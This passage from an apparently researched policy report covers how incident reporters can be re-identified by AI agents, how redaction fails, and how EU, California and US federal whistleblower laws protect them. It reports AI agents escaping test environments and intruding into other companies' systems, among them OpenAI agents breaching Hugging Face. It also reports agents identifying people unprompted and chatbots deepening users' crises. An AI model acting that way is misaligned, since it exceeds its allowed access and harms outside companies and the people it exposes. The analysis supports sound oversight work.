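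Wen and Li extended the interview tests to all 1,250 transcripts. On the first pass, their agent had a high-confidence candidate for 124. In 60 of these it had only found Anthropic's data set, and in three it had found a business. They then repeated the search and accepted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a match is correct, because an agent can repeat the same mistake.

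Wen and Li measured accuracy by having a language model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages. The five best model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. They were unusually easy to look up, so the figure does not apply to the general population. The difference from the 3.4% suggests that identification depends heavily on how much a person has already put online.

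The user in case B is more like the people in another experiment. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths replaced by placeholders. The agent combined hints about place, job, research topic and dates from different conversations and named one person. The researchers could check the answer because the logs came from a group of at most 12 users. One success cannot establish how common this is, but Ko and colleagues worry about chat logs in particular because chatbots ask follow-up questions, and users add a little more detail each time they answer.

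### How far interviews resemble incident reports

Like incident reports, the interviews are first-hand accounts of work in ordinary prose, and an editor may have removed the names from either but left the projects and roles. Wen and Li found that nearly half of the identifying details in their artificial interviews came up in the first answer, where people described their jobs. An incident form that starts by asking for the reporter's role would collect much the same information.

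The main difference is what a stranger can find online. Scientists publish their work, so an agent has something to match against. In Wen and Li's tests, model set-ups confidently and correctly identified an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. The contractor in case A, who saw an AI agent enter an outside company's system, has probably never published anything about that agent. Lermen and colleagues also cite research in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, which are perhaps closer to incident reports than interviews are.

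An employer with its own records and perhaps only eight suspects can identify someone much more easily than a stranger can. None of these experiments gave the attacker that kind of private information, but Lermen and colleagues found that reducing the number of candidates from 89,000 to 1,000 raised recall from 55% to 68% at 90% precision. The interview results therefore probably overstate the risk that the public would identify the contractor and understate the risk that the developer would.

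### Rewriting a report

The simplest defence is software that finds and masks names, places and organisations. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that one such commercial tool, from Microsoft Azure, failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical data set.

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model set-up had already identified, which is why the starting figure is so high.

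| Change to the text | Average share identified | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Nothing |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62% | Little, but roles and projects remain |
| Mask them, then paraphrase the text | 46% | Exact wording |
| Delete phrases that a trained model marks as risky | 35% | The most distinctive facts |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34% | The truth of the account |

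The averages include some weak models. In 85% of the masked interviews, at least one model set-up could still identify the person. Adding false details would be unacceptable in most incident reports, because a developer might look for a fault in the wrong place. It was also not fully effective, since some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

Wen and Li also tried telling the models not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 22%. This could help a company that runs a chatbot, but a body that publishes a report can't control the instructions readers give their own models.

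Rewriting is better at hiding an author's style. Staufer and colleagues built a tool that first removes or generalises risky terms and then has a language model rewrite the result in neutral prose. On film reviews by 62 people, it reduced the accuracy of author-identification software from 98.8% to 31.2%. Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so some of the style survived. The rewritten reviews scored up to 73.1% on a measure of similarity in meaning, but this is not the share of facts that survived. A report could score well even if the rewriting had changed "the agent may have copied the file" to "the agent copied the file", so an investigator would still have to compare the two versions.

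### Attacking the text before release

A receiving body can test an edited report by trying to identify the person from it. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) scores the risk of each phrase, alone or combined with others, using five signals that include a web search. An editor could remove the riskiest phrases and run the test again. Wen and Li's method of deleting marked phrases goes further by using a model trained on records of what had given people away in earlier attacks. It changed only 2.6% of the characters, but these were often the ones that made an account informative.

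The number of people identified depends heavily on the attacker. On the same 143 unedited interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42% of the people, while a version of the newer GPT-5.6 Terra identified 95%. A body that tested its reports with the weaker model would approve many from which the stronger one could identify the reporter. Even if a strong model fails to identify a reporter, a later model might succeed, or the reporter might post something online after the release that makes identification possible.

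Testing creates a risk of its own if the body sends the text to an outside AI company. The body could instead run a model on its own computers, since two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download. The model's web searches would still go to outside services, and a search for "harp teacher Norwich hospital" might be revealing by itself.

These tests should also include private knowledge. For case A, an official who had not worked on the report could try to guess the author from a list of the eight people with their shifts and duties. If the official guesses correctly because only one of the eight handled the configuration error, the editor knows which sentence to change.

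An incident-reporting body may also identify people by accident when it uses an AI agent to look for trends. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary analytical question that didn't require identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 singled out the shared person in 77% of the tests and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these figures to 7% and zero, but it also lowered the agents' average scores on the task, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5.

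### Asking the reporter to check

Reporters have knowledge that software lacks, such as who stayed behind after a meeting. In Staufer and colleagues' tool, the whistleblower can change the risk level the software assigns to each term. The researchers also cite European data protection authorities, who say that anonymisation cannot be fully automated. In *MARI*, Peterson, Zhao and colleagues (2023) likewise chose a design with a human editor, because existing redaction tools removed useful information and missed identifying details.

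People are not very good at spotting and removing identifying details without help. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments that each revealed one fact about its author. Participants recognised when a comment revealed the author's location 67% of the time, but recognised occupation only 21% of the time. When they were told the fact and asked to rewrite the comment to hide it, they succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT on the same task.

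Most participants paraphrased, which often left the identifying detail in place. Making the detail more general or leaving it out worked more often. One participant hid the author's qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another deleted a different word but kept "MBA", so the edit hid nothing.

The participants were editing comments by strangers, so real reporters might do better with their own accounts. A receiving body could help by asking reporters who else knew each fact, whom they have told, and whether any of it has appeared online, instead of just sending them the text for approval. It would have to ask before deleting their contact details.

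### Categories or a written account

Another approach is to publish only the broad categories that Pustozerova and colleagues recommend, without any prose, so that the report cannot reveal a spelling habit or a remark about "our" meeting.

The categories have to be very broad to hide individual reports. Suppose a form has five questions with six possible answers each. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and if 1,000 reports were spread among them at random, with every combination equally likely, about 88% would be the only report with their combination. Three questions with four answers each would give only 64 combinations, with an average of about 16 reports in each. Real reports would cluster around common problems, but an unusual incident could still have a unique combination, and it may be the one that other developers most need to hear about. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that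 rare combinations identify people if the categories are too fine, but that overly coarse categories hide differences that matter.

The main argument for a written account is that it can explain causes. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every part of an AI agent works as intended and the harm comes from how the parts interact. A form with a field for the failed component has no correct entry for such a case. They also want investigators to keep full message histories and records of the tools an agent used, though they say a body should disclose less than this.

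Good categories are also hard to choose before reading any accounts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers started with 53 categories and reduced them to 28 after repeatedly reading the logs and discussing disagreements. They found that conversations tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest, a topic that a form written in advance might have left out.

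Classification can also introduce errors. Moore and colleagues had a language model label the messages and compared a sample of its labels with human labels, using a score on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.57 overall but only 0.08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so a published count for that category would be nearly worthless. Readers can find and correct such mistakes only if they have the original text.

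A sensible compromise is to give investigators the full account but publish only categories and a short, newly written explanation of the cause. For case A, the explanation might be that the agent reused a password it had found in a test file. Other developers could then check for the same weakness without learning the date, the version or who noticed. But if only one person on the team had known about the password, even that sentence would risk identifying them.

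### Text that survives under a black box

Redaction fails if the published file still contains the original words. A PDF stores text separately from shapes, so drawing a black rectangle over a name may leave the name underneath, where a reader can recover it by copying the passage into another document. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, made this mistake in a court filing, and journalists read the hidden passages within hours.

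A scanned page can have a similar fault, because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make the page searchable. Some programs also save changes by adding them to the end of a PDF, which can leave an earlier version inside the file. The file's metadata may also contain a name.

Even when a name has been properly deleted, a black box of exactly the same width can help readers guess it. In most fonts, "Li" takes up much less space than "Montgomery". If the box in case A fits only two of the eight people's names, the anonymity set falls from eight to two.

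It is safer to replace each name in the original document with a fixed-length marker, such as "[person]", and then create a new PDF. Someone should search the finished file for the deleted names and try copying text from it. Turning every page into an image also removes hidden text, but makes a long log harder to search and prevents blind readers from using a screen reader.

### Other people in a chat log

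In case B, the sister and the doctor need protection even if the user does not want any. An editor could call them "relative 1" and "doctor 1" throughout the log, so that an investigator can still follow who did what. But every new fact about relative 1 makes her easier to recognise. If the user goes public under their own name, "the user's sister" may be enough to identify her, and the editor would then have to remove her diagnosis as well as her name.

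Moore and colleagues' study of harmful conversations used several safeguards that a receiving body could copy. An ethics board approved the study, and every survey question was optional. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, supplied some of the logs with its members' consent and had identifiers removed before the researchers saw them. The researchers de-identified every log before analysing it, and they released their categories and labelling software but not the full logs.

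These measures reduce the risk to people named in the logs, but they are not a substitute for those people's consent. Family members provided some of the logs, so the people who wrote the messages may not have chosen to share them. Some participants had also given their logs to journalists. A reader might be able to match one of the study's short quotations to a news story, which would identify both the participant and their relatives.

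A report may describe harm to someone other than the person who submitted it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, including second-hand accounts. The researchers withheld the written answers to protect privacy. Others can ask for the de-identified categories but need approval and a data-use agreement. Withholding the answers protects people who may not know that a report about them exists, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the researchers interpreted each account.

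A receiving body could collect less in the first place by asking for only the harmful message and a few messages before it. In case B, this might leave out any mention of the sister, but it could also leave out the cause if the crisis built up over weeks. The body could start with the short extract and ask for more only if investigators cannot explain the chatbot's answer from it.

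## What the law protects and where reporting creates legal risk

Confidentiality rules limit who may learn a reporter's name, but the employer may still work out who wrote the report, even if the receiving body edits it carefully. The reporter then needs the protection of retaliation laws, which limit what an employer may do to someone for reporting.

Anonymity and protection from retaliation can work against each other. To win a retaliation case, a worker usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had reported. Suppose the contractor in case A, who saw an AI agent enter an outside company's live system, reports it through an anonymous inbox and loses the contract a month later. To claim protection, the contractor has to give up anonymity by proving that they sent the report, perhaps with the inbox's access code. They may also need evidence that the developer had identified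 them, such as a message between two managers, which the developer holds.

A worker who raises a concern openly and in writing has a dated record of what the employer knew, which makes a later claim easier to prove. However, the employer can also retaliate more easily because it knows who raised the concern.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own laws. It covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected somebody reporting an AI problem only if the problem fell within one of the older fields.

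Reporters qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and that the directive covered it. They keep that protection if they made an honest mistake, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

Staff who handle a report have a broad duty of confidentiality. Without the reporter's explicit consent, they may not reveal to anyone else the reporter's identity or any information from which it could be deduced "directly or indirectly". In case A, an official who told the developer the exact minute of the intrusion might breach this duty without mentioning a name, because the time narrows eight suspects to three.

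Member states can decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. In a country that does not require this, an authority could ignore an anonymous report without violating the directive. But if an employer later identifies and punishes an anonymous reporter, that person has the same protection as someone who gave their name.

European Union law defines retaliation broadly to include dismissal, blacklisting across an industry, a bad reference, the early end of a contract for services, and psychiatric referral. Once a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had good grounds. On this wording, the reporter does not have to prove what the employer knew, which is unusually generous. However, an employer that could show it did not know who reported would still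 have a strong defence.

Protection also covers people who help a reporter, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation through their own work. This is valuable when only a few people could have made the report. If the developer in case A punishes the colleague who had complained about the agent's safeguards, that colleague may have a claim even without having reported anything.

The directive covers people who learned of a breach through work, including the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It therefore does not cover the user in case B, whose chatbot worsened a mental health crisis. Among outside researchers, a consultant whom a developer hires to test a model should qualify, but it is doubtful whether an academic who tests a public chatbot without ever dealing with its developer would. The directive does not require EU citizenship, but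 an engineer dismissed in Texas for reporting to the European Commission's AI Office could not count on a European court to reverse the dismissal.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its main whistleblower protection to a "covered employee", one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer of frontier models may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must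 report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers narrowed the group of protected people late in the process. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, suggests that a court could read the definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer may not know which reading applies until after being dismissed.

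Employees outside the group can use California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. This includes suspected violations of SB 53. They have no similar protection for reporting a danger that doesn't violate any law.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action it has taken in response. Updating an anonymous reporter requires a two-way channel, such as an anonymous inbox. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

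LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who used the channel, particularly if they restrict it to covered employees, and notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. It also found that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

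If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. If the judge thinks there is only a 60% chance of that, the developer loses, because the standard is much higher than 60%. The judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether the punishment will frighten the employee's colleagues into silence.

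The state's penalty is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent because it can bring damages and legal fees, but the employee has to be willing to sue.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, users or outside researchers. The exclusion of contractors is serious because frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The law also applies only to employment contracts governed by California law, which excludes most staff abroad. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such developers from public information, OpenAI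 and xAI, although others may have crossed the threshold since.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or threaten 50 people.

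Workers could make protected reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then take the case to a federal court if the department did not decide it within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

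The bill does not create an anonymous channel or require recipients of a report to keep the reporter's name secret. A retaliation complaint would also identify the worker, because the department would have to notify everyone named in it, including the employer. The bill covers only people who work for the company, so it would not protect users or outside researchers. It does not mention workers abroad, and American courts generally assume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise.

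AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes letting courts step in once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, instead of only after the worker has won. AIWI also wants to protect workers who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive already has a similar rule.

The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. In late September 2026 its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

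Congress could also change the effect of California's SB 53. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft later split into several bills, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would also federalise frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so workers could lose the state's protections. How much they lost would depend on the federal section that replaced them.

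| | EU directive | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, through national laws | Yes | No |
| Whom it protects | People who learned of a breach through work, including contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of EU law in listed fields and of the AI Act | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses |
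| Must outside authorities keep the name secret? | Yes, with exceptions for legal proceedings | No general duty | No general duty |
| Who is left out | Users and most people with no link through work | Contractors, users, outside researchers and most staff abroad | Users, outside researchers and probably staff abroad |

### Disputed dismissals at AI companies

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first engineers and was soon promoted, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim claims to have complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok, and to have been fired in September 2025 just before giving its leaders a presentation on safety. The complaint also alleges that Kim's supervisor misrepresented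 measurements of a model to avoid testing required by EU law, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Neither company had responded when the two outlets published, so only Kim's account was available.

Kim lost the job about two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, so the claim has to rest on older law. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of suspected illegality, which may be why the complaint argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", rather than only that Grok was dangerous.

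Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which the executive denies. In both cases the company already knew who had raised the concern, so the dispute is about the company's motive rather than anonymity. Laws that make the employer prove its reasons are most useful here, because the employer controls most of the evidence.

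Retaliation laws might not protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 in a dispute over their handling of sensitive information. These laws cover particular kinds of report to particular recipients, so a conversation with an outside evaluator could be unprotected even if the evaluator needed the information.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Besides dismissing a reporter, an employer can sue them for breaching a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret, or remind departing staff that it could. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

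Under the EU directive, a reporter who had reasonable grounds to think that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and can ask a court to dismiss claims for defamation, copyright infringement or disclosure of trade secrets. No employment contract can remove these rights. The word "necessary" limits how much a reporter can disclose. In case A, the contractor could justify sending the part of the log that records the intrusion, but would have trouble justifying a copy of the whole code base.

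In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a narrower immunity. It protects people, including contractors and consultants, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosure to a journalist, a public incident database or a nonprofit, and it does not apply if the reporter suspects a danger but no violation of law.

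SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill would stop employers from using contracts to waive the remedies it provides. AIWI wants the bill to also ban employers from impeding or discouraging reports, as a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule already does for reports about possible securities violations. Such a ban would be useful because an unenforceable agreement can still silence people who do not know it is unenforceable or cannot afford a lawyer to find out.

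The three laws protect workers from retaliation, so none of them clearly prevents a company from closing an outside researcher's account for breaking its terms of use.

### Who can demand the file

A body that receives reports can keep a reporter's identity confidential only as far as the law allows. The EU directive lets authorities reveal it where the law requires this for an investigation or court case and the disclosure is necessary and proportionate, for example so that an accused person can mount a defence. The authority must first warn the reporter and explain why in writing, unless the warning would endanger the investigation or the case.

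Public-records requests are a separate threat in the United States, where anyone can ask a government agency for its documents. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from such requests, but a party to a lawsuit can still ask a court to order disclosure. The state could argue that it received the information in confidence, and a judge would then weigh the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. LawAI points out that SB 53 also sets no confidentiality requirements for the attorney general's reporting channel.

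A private incident database generally has even less protection. If a court orders the operator to produce the email address behind a report, the operator can contest the order but has to obey if it loses. Deleting the address at that point may itself be an offence, because it destroys evidence the court wants. To avoid this, the operator has to delete identifying details on a regular schedule before any dispute begins.

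The EU directive requires companies and authorities to keep a record of every report for as long as is necessary and proportionate. A European authority therefore could not simply copy NASA's practice of returning the reporter's details and destroying the original report. It would need to show that it no longer required the record.

People accused in a report also have rights. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and for any available information about where the data came from. A report that accuses a manager contains the manager's personal data, so the manager can ask for both. EU law also guarantees accused people the presumption of innocence, a hearing and access to their file, and requires authorities to protect their identity during an investigation.

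Suppose the report in case A quotes the manager telling two people to keep the intrusion quiet, and the manager asks to see the report. If the authority hands over the quotation, the manager will know that one of those two people reported the remark. The GDPR allows an organisation to withhold material that would harm other people's rights, so the authority could instead tell the manager that they are accused of discouraging staff from reporting an intrusion. That may be enough for the manager to answer the accusation at first. If the authority later wants to impose a penalty based on the remark, fairness may require it to reveal the exact words, which could expose the reporter.

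The same right of access can help people who have been harmed. The user in case B lives in England, where people also have this right, and could obtain the chat log from the provider without giving a reason.

### Reports that incriminate the reporter

Whistleblower laws generally protect the act of reporting but leave the reporter liable for their own part in the event. If the contractor in case A had given the agent the wrong network permissions, an honest report would include that fact. The EU directive would protect the contractor from a claim over the disclosure, but it would not excuse the mistake. SB 53 and the federal bill have no equivalent of the penalty waiver that US aviation regulators give pilots.

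In the United States, the constitutional right to silence offers little help to people who volunteer a report. It prevents the government from compelling them to give evidence against themselves, but a prosecutor could still use an admission they made voluntarily.

A person who had a role in the incident can talk to a lawyer before writing anything, since those conversations are normally confidential. The lawyer needs to be their own, because a company's legal department represents the company and could pass on what it hears. An anonymous reporter can also leave out their own role, but this may mislead the investigator about the cause, and it could look like concealment if the reporter's identity comes out later.

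### Evidence that is illegal to hold

Some evidence of AI incidents is illegal to possess. The most serious example is child sexual abuse material, which image generators can produce and which has been found in their training data. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess this material, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for researchers, whistleblowers or incident databases.

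A person who has fewer than three images has a narrow defence if they act promptly and in good faith, show the images to nobody except law enforcement, and either take reasonable steps to destroy them or report them to the police and give the police access. A reporter who attached the images to an AI incident form would lose this defence and leave the receiving body holding illegal material too. The EU directive does not help here, because it does not protect reporters for obtaining evidence if obtaining it was a crime in its own right.

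The ordinary advice to preserve the evidence is therefore wrong for this material. A reporter can describe what the system did and give the product, version and time without saving or forwarding an image. The police or an authorised hotline, such as the one run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, should handle the image itself. An incident form should show this warning above the upload button, and a body that receives such a file by mistake needs a procedure to stop its ordinary staff from opening or copying it.

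Investigators checking the report face the same restriction, so they can't rerun a prompt to see whether it produces another illegal image, even though reproducing a failure is normally one of the best checks they have. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University found a partial solution when searching for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed many of the matches. This method only works for images that the authorities have already catalogued, so testing whether an AI system creates new ones requires legal permission.

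### The privilege for patient-safety reports

US health care has much stronger secrecy. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes certain safety reports privileged, which means a court generally cannot order anyone to produce them or accept them as evidence. As in aviation, the aim is to learn about mistakes that staff would otherwise hide.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, a nurse can report a mistake through the hospital's internal safety system, and the hospital can pass the report to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that analyses reports from many hospitals. The report and the analysis are privileged, so lawyers for an injured patient and people who file public-records requests generally cannot obtain them. The government can fine anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses them. The act also forbids hospitals from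 punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

The privilege has exceptions. After reading a report privately, a judge can release it for a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. An employee suing over retaliation may also be able to use a report. The privilege does not cover original medical records, so a hospital cannot hide a patient's chart by sending a copy to the safety organisation.

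Suppose an AI system that reads brain scans misses a haemorrhage, and the patient suffers permanent damage. The patient can obtain the scan and the medical chart, which show what went wrong. But a nurse may have reported two months earlier that the same software had missed two other haemorrhages. The privilege could keep that report from the patient, even though it might decide whether the hospital was negligent by showing that the hospital knew about the danger and kept using the system.

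Defenders of the privilege can reply, as defenders of confidential aviation reporting do, that the nurse might never have written the report without it. That reply is weaker when managers received the warning and ignored it, because the secrecy then benefits the hospital more than the nurse.

Florida voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of harmful medical incidents. A hospital later argued that the federal privilege overrode this right. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, holding that the privilege did not cover records that state law required the hospital to keep.

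People like the user in case B would raise the same objection to a law that copied the privilege for AI. If the chatbot's provider had sent a protected body several reports of similar crises, the user's lawyers might never learn that the company had known about them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting the reporter's name and personal admissions while leaving logs, test results and warnings to management available to the courts. Injured people would then keep most of the evidence they need, but some companies would share less because those records are the most likely to make them lose a lawsuit.

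### Case A in the EU and in California

If the contractor in case A works in the EU, the directive covers them whether they are self-employed or work for a supplier. They would have the same protection whether they reported to a national authority or the AI Office. The first difficulty is identifying a breach of EU law. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether the exemption covers an agent that left its test environment by accident, but the contractor needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the law applies. An intrusion into another company's computers may also breach EU rules on network security or personal data.

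If the developer then ended the contract early, a court would presume retaliation, and the developer would have to prove it had another reason. The contractor had permission to read the logs, so copying the relevant lines would probably not be a crime, even if it broke the developer's rules. Going straight to a newspaper would be riskier, because the directive protects public disclosure only if official channels have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if an outside report would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed.

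In California the same contractor would be in a much weaker position, because both SB 53 and the general whistleblower law protect only employees. The contractor could argue that they are legally an employee. California presumes that workers are employees unless the hiring company proves otherwise, and a tester doing the developer's core work under its direction might succeed. But the contractor would have to win that dispute before pursuing a whistleblower claim.

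Even a permanent employee could have trouble using SB 53. The intrusion hurt nobody and may not have come close to the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It may not count as a critical safety incident either, so the developer's silence may be lawful. The employee would have a better case if the developer had violated its own published safety framework or misled the public about the risk. Otherwise, the employee could report a suspected violation of computer-crime law to the authorities under the general statute. The federal bill would protect contractors as well as employees if they reasonably believed the developer had broken a federal law or failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

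Telephoning the outside company directly could be the contractor's least protected choice, even though that company most needs to know. The EU directive protects reports made through the developer's internal channel, reports to authorities and public disclosures, and a private call to the outside company does not clearly fit any of these. The company is also not among the recipients listed in SB 53 or the federal bill. The contractor would do better to report to an authority and ask it to pass on the warning, although the company's systems would stay exposed until an official did so.

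## Deciding who may see which parts of a report

An authority that passes on the contractor's warning in case A has to decide how much of the report each reader gets. If it sends everyone the same version, it will either expose the contractor or leave the outside company without the details it needs to find the AI agent's intrusion.

### What openness buys and what it costs

Publishing details lets outsiders test a company's account of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors then examined the known facts in public. They asked, for example, how hard the test environment had been to escape and whether the task had put the agents under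 strong pressure to succeed.

Public disclosure can also lead other developers to check their own systems. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own data after OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar incidents. A confidential report to one regulator would probably not have prompted that review.

Public pressure may have changed OpenAI's position on regulation too. The company opposed California's first frontier safety bill in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, such as wanting state law to become the model for a national standard.

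The same details can help attackers. Hugging Face's account of the breach identified two flaws in its dataset-processing software, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A company can fix its own software before publishing, but another company with a similar flaw may learn about it at the same time as attackers.

Companies may also stop volunteering information. A candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Arnold and Llerena write that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more will face more scrutiny. When California sued OpenAI in November over the breach, the company complained that the lawsuit "appears to single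 out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will make companies more secretive. Several companies disclosed incidents in the months after the breach, but often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

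### Four versions of the report in case A

Tiered access means giving different readers more or less detailed versions of the same report. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly aims to get usable information to "the right sets of actors". A receiving body could prepare four versions of the report in case A. The last column applies if the accused developer obtains that version.

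| Version and reader | What it would hold | Whom the developer could suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Full file, for investigators | The contractor's contact details or inbox, complete logs, the time to the minute and the configuration error | The contractor |
| Technical version, for affected developers | How the agent got in, the account it created, a 24-hour window and the kind of safeguard that failed | All eight people with access to the logs |
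| Coded record, for researchers | "Agent; internal testing; unauthorised access; no known damage", with the year | All eight, if the developer recognises the event |
| Summary, for the public | An AI agent under test entered another company's system without permission | Nobody in particular, if several incidents fit |

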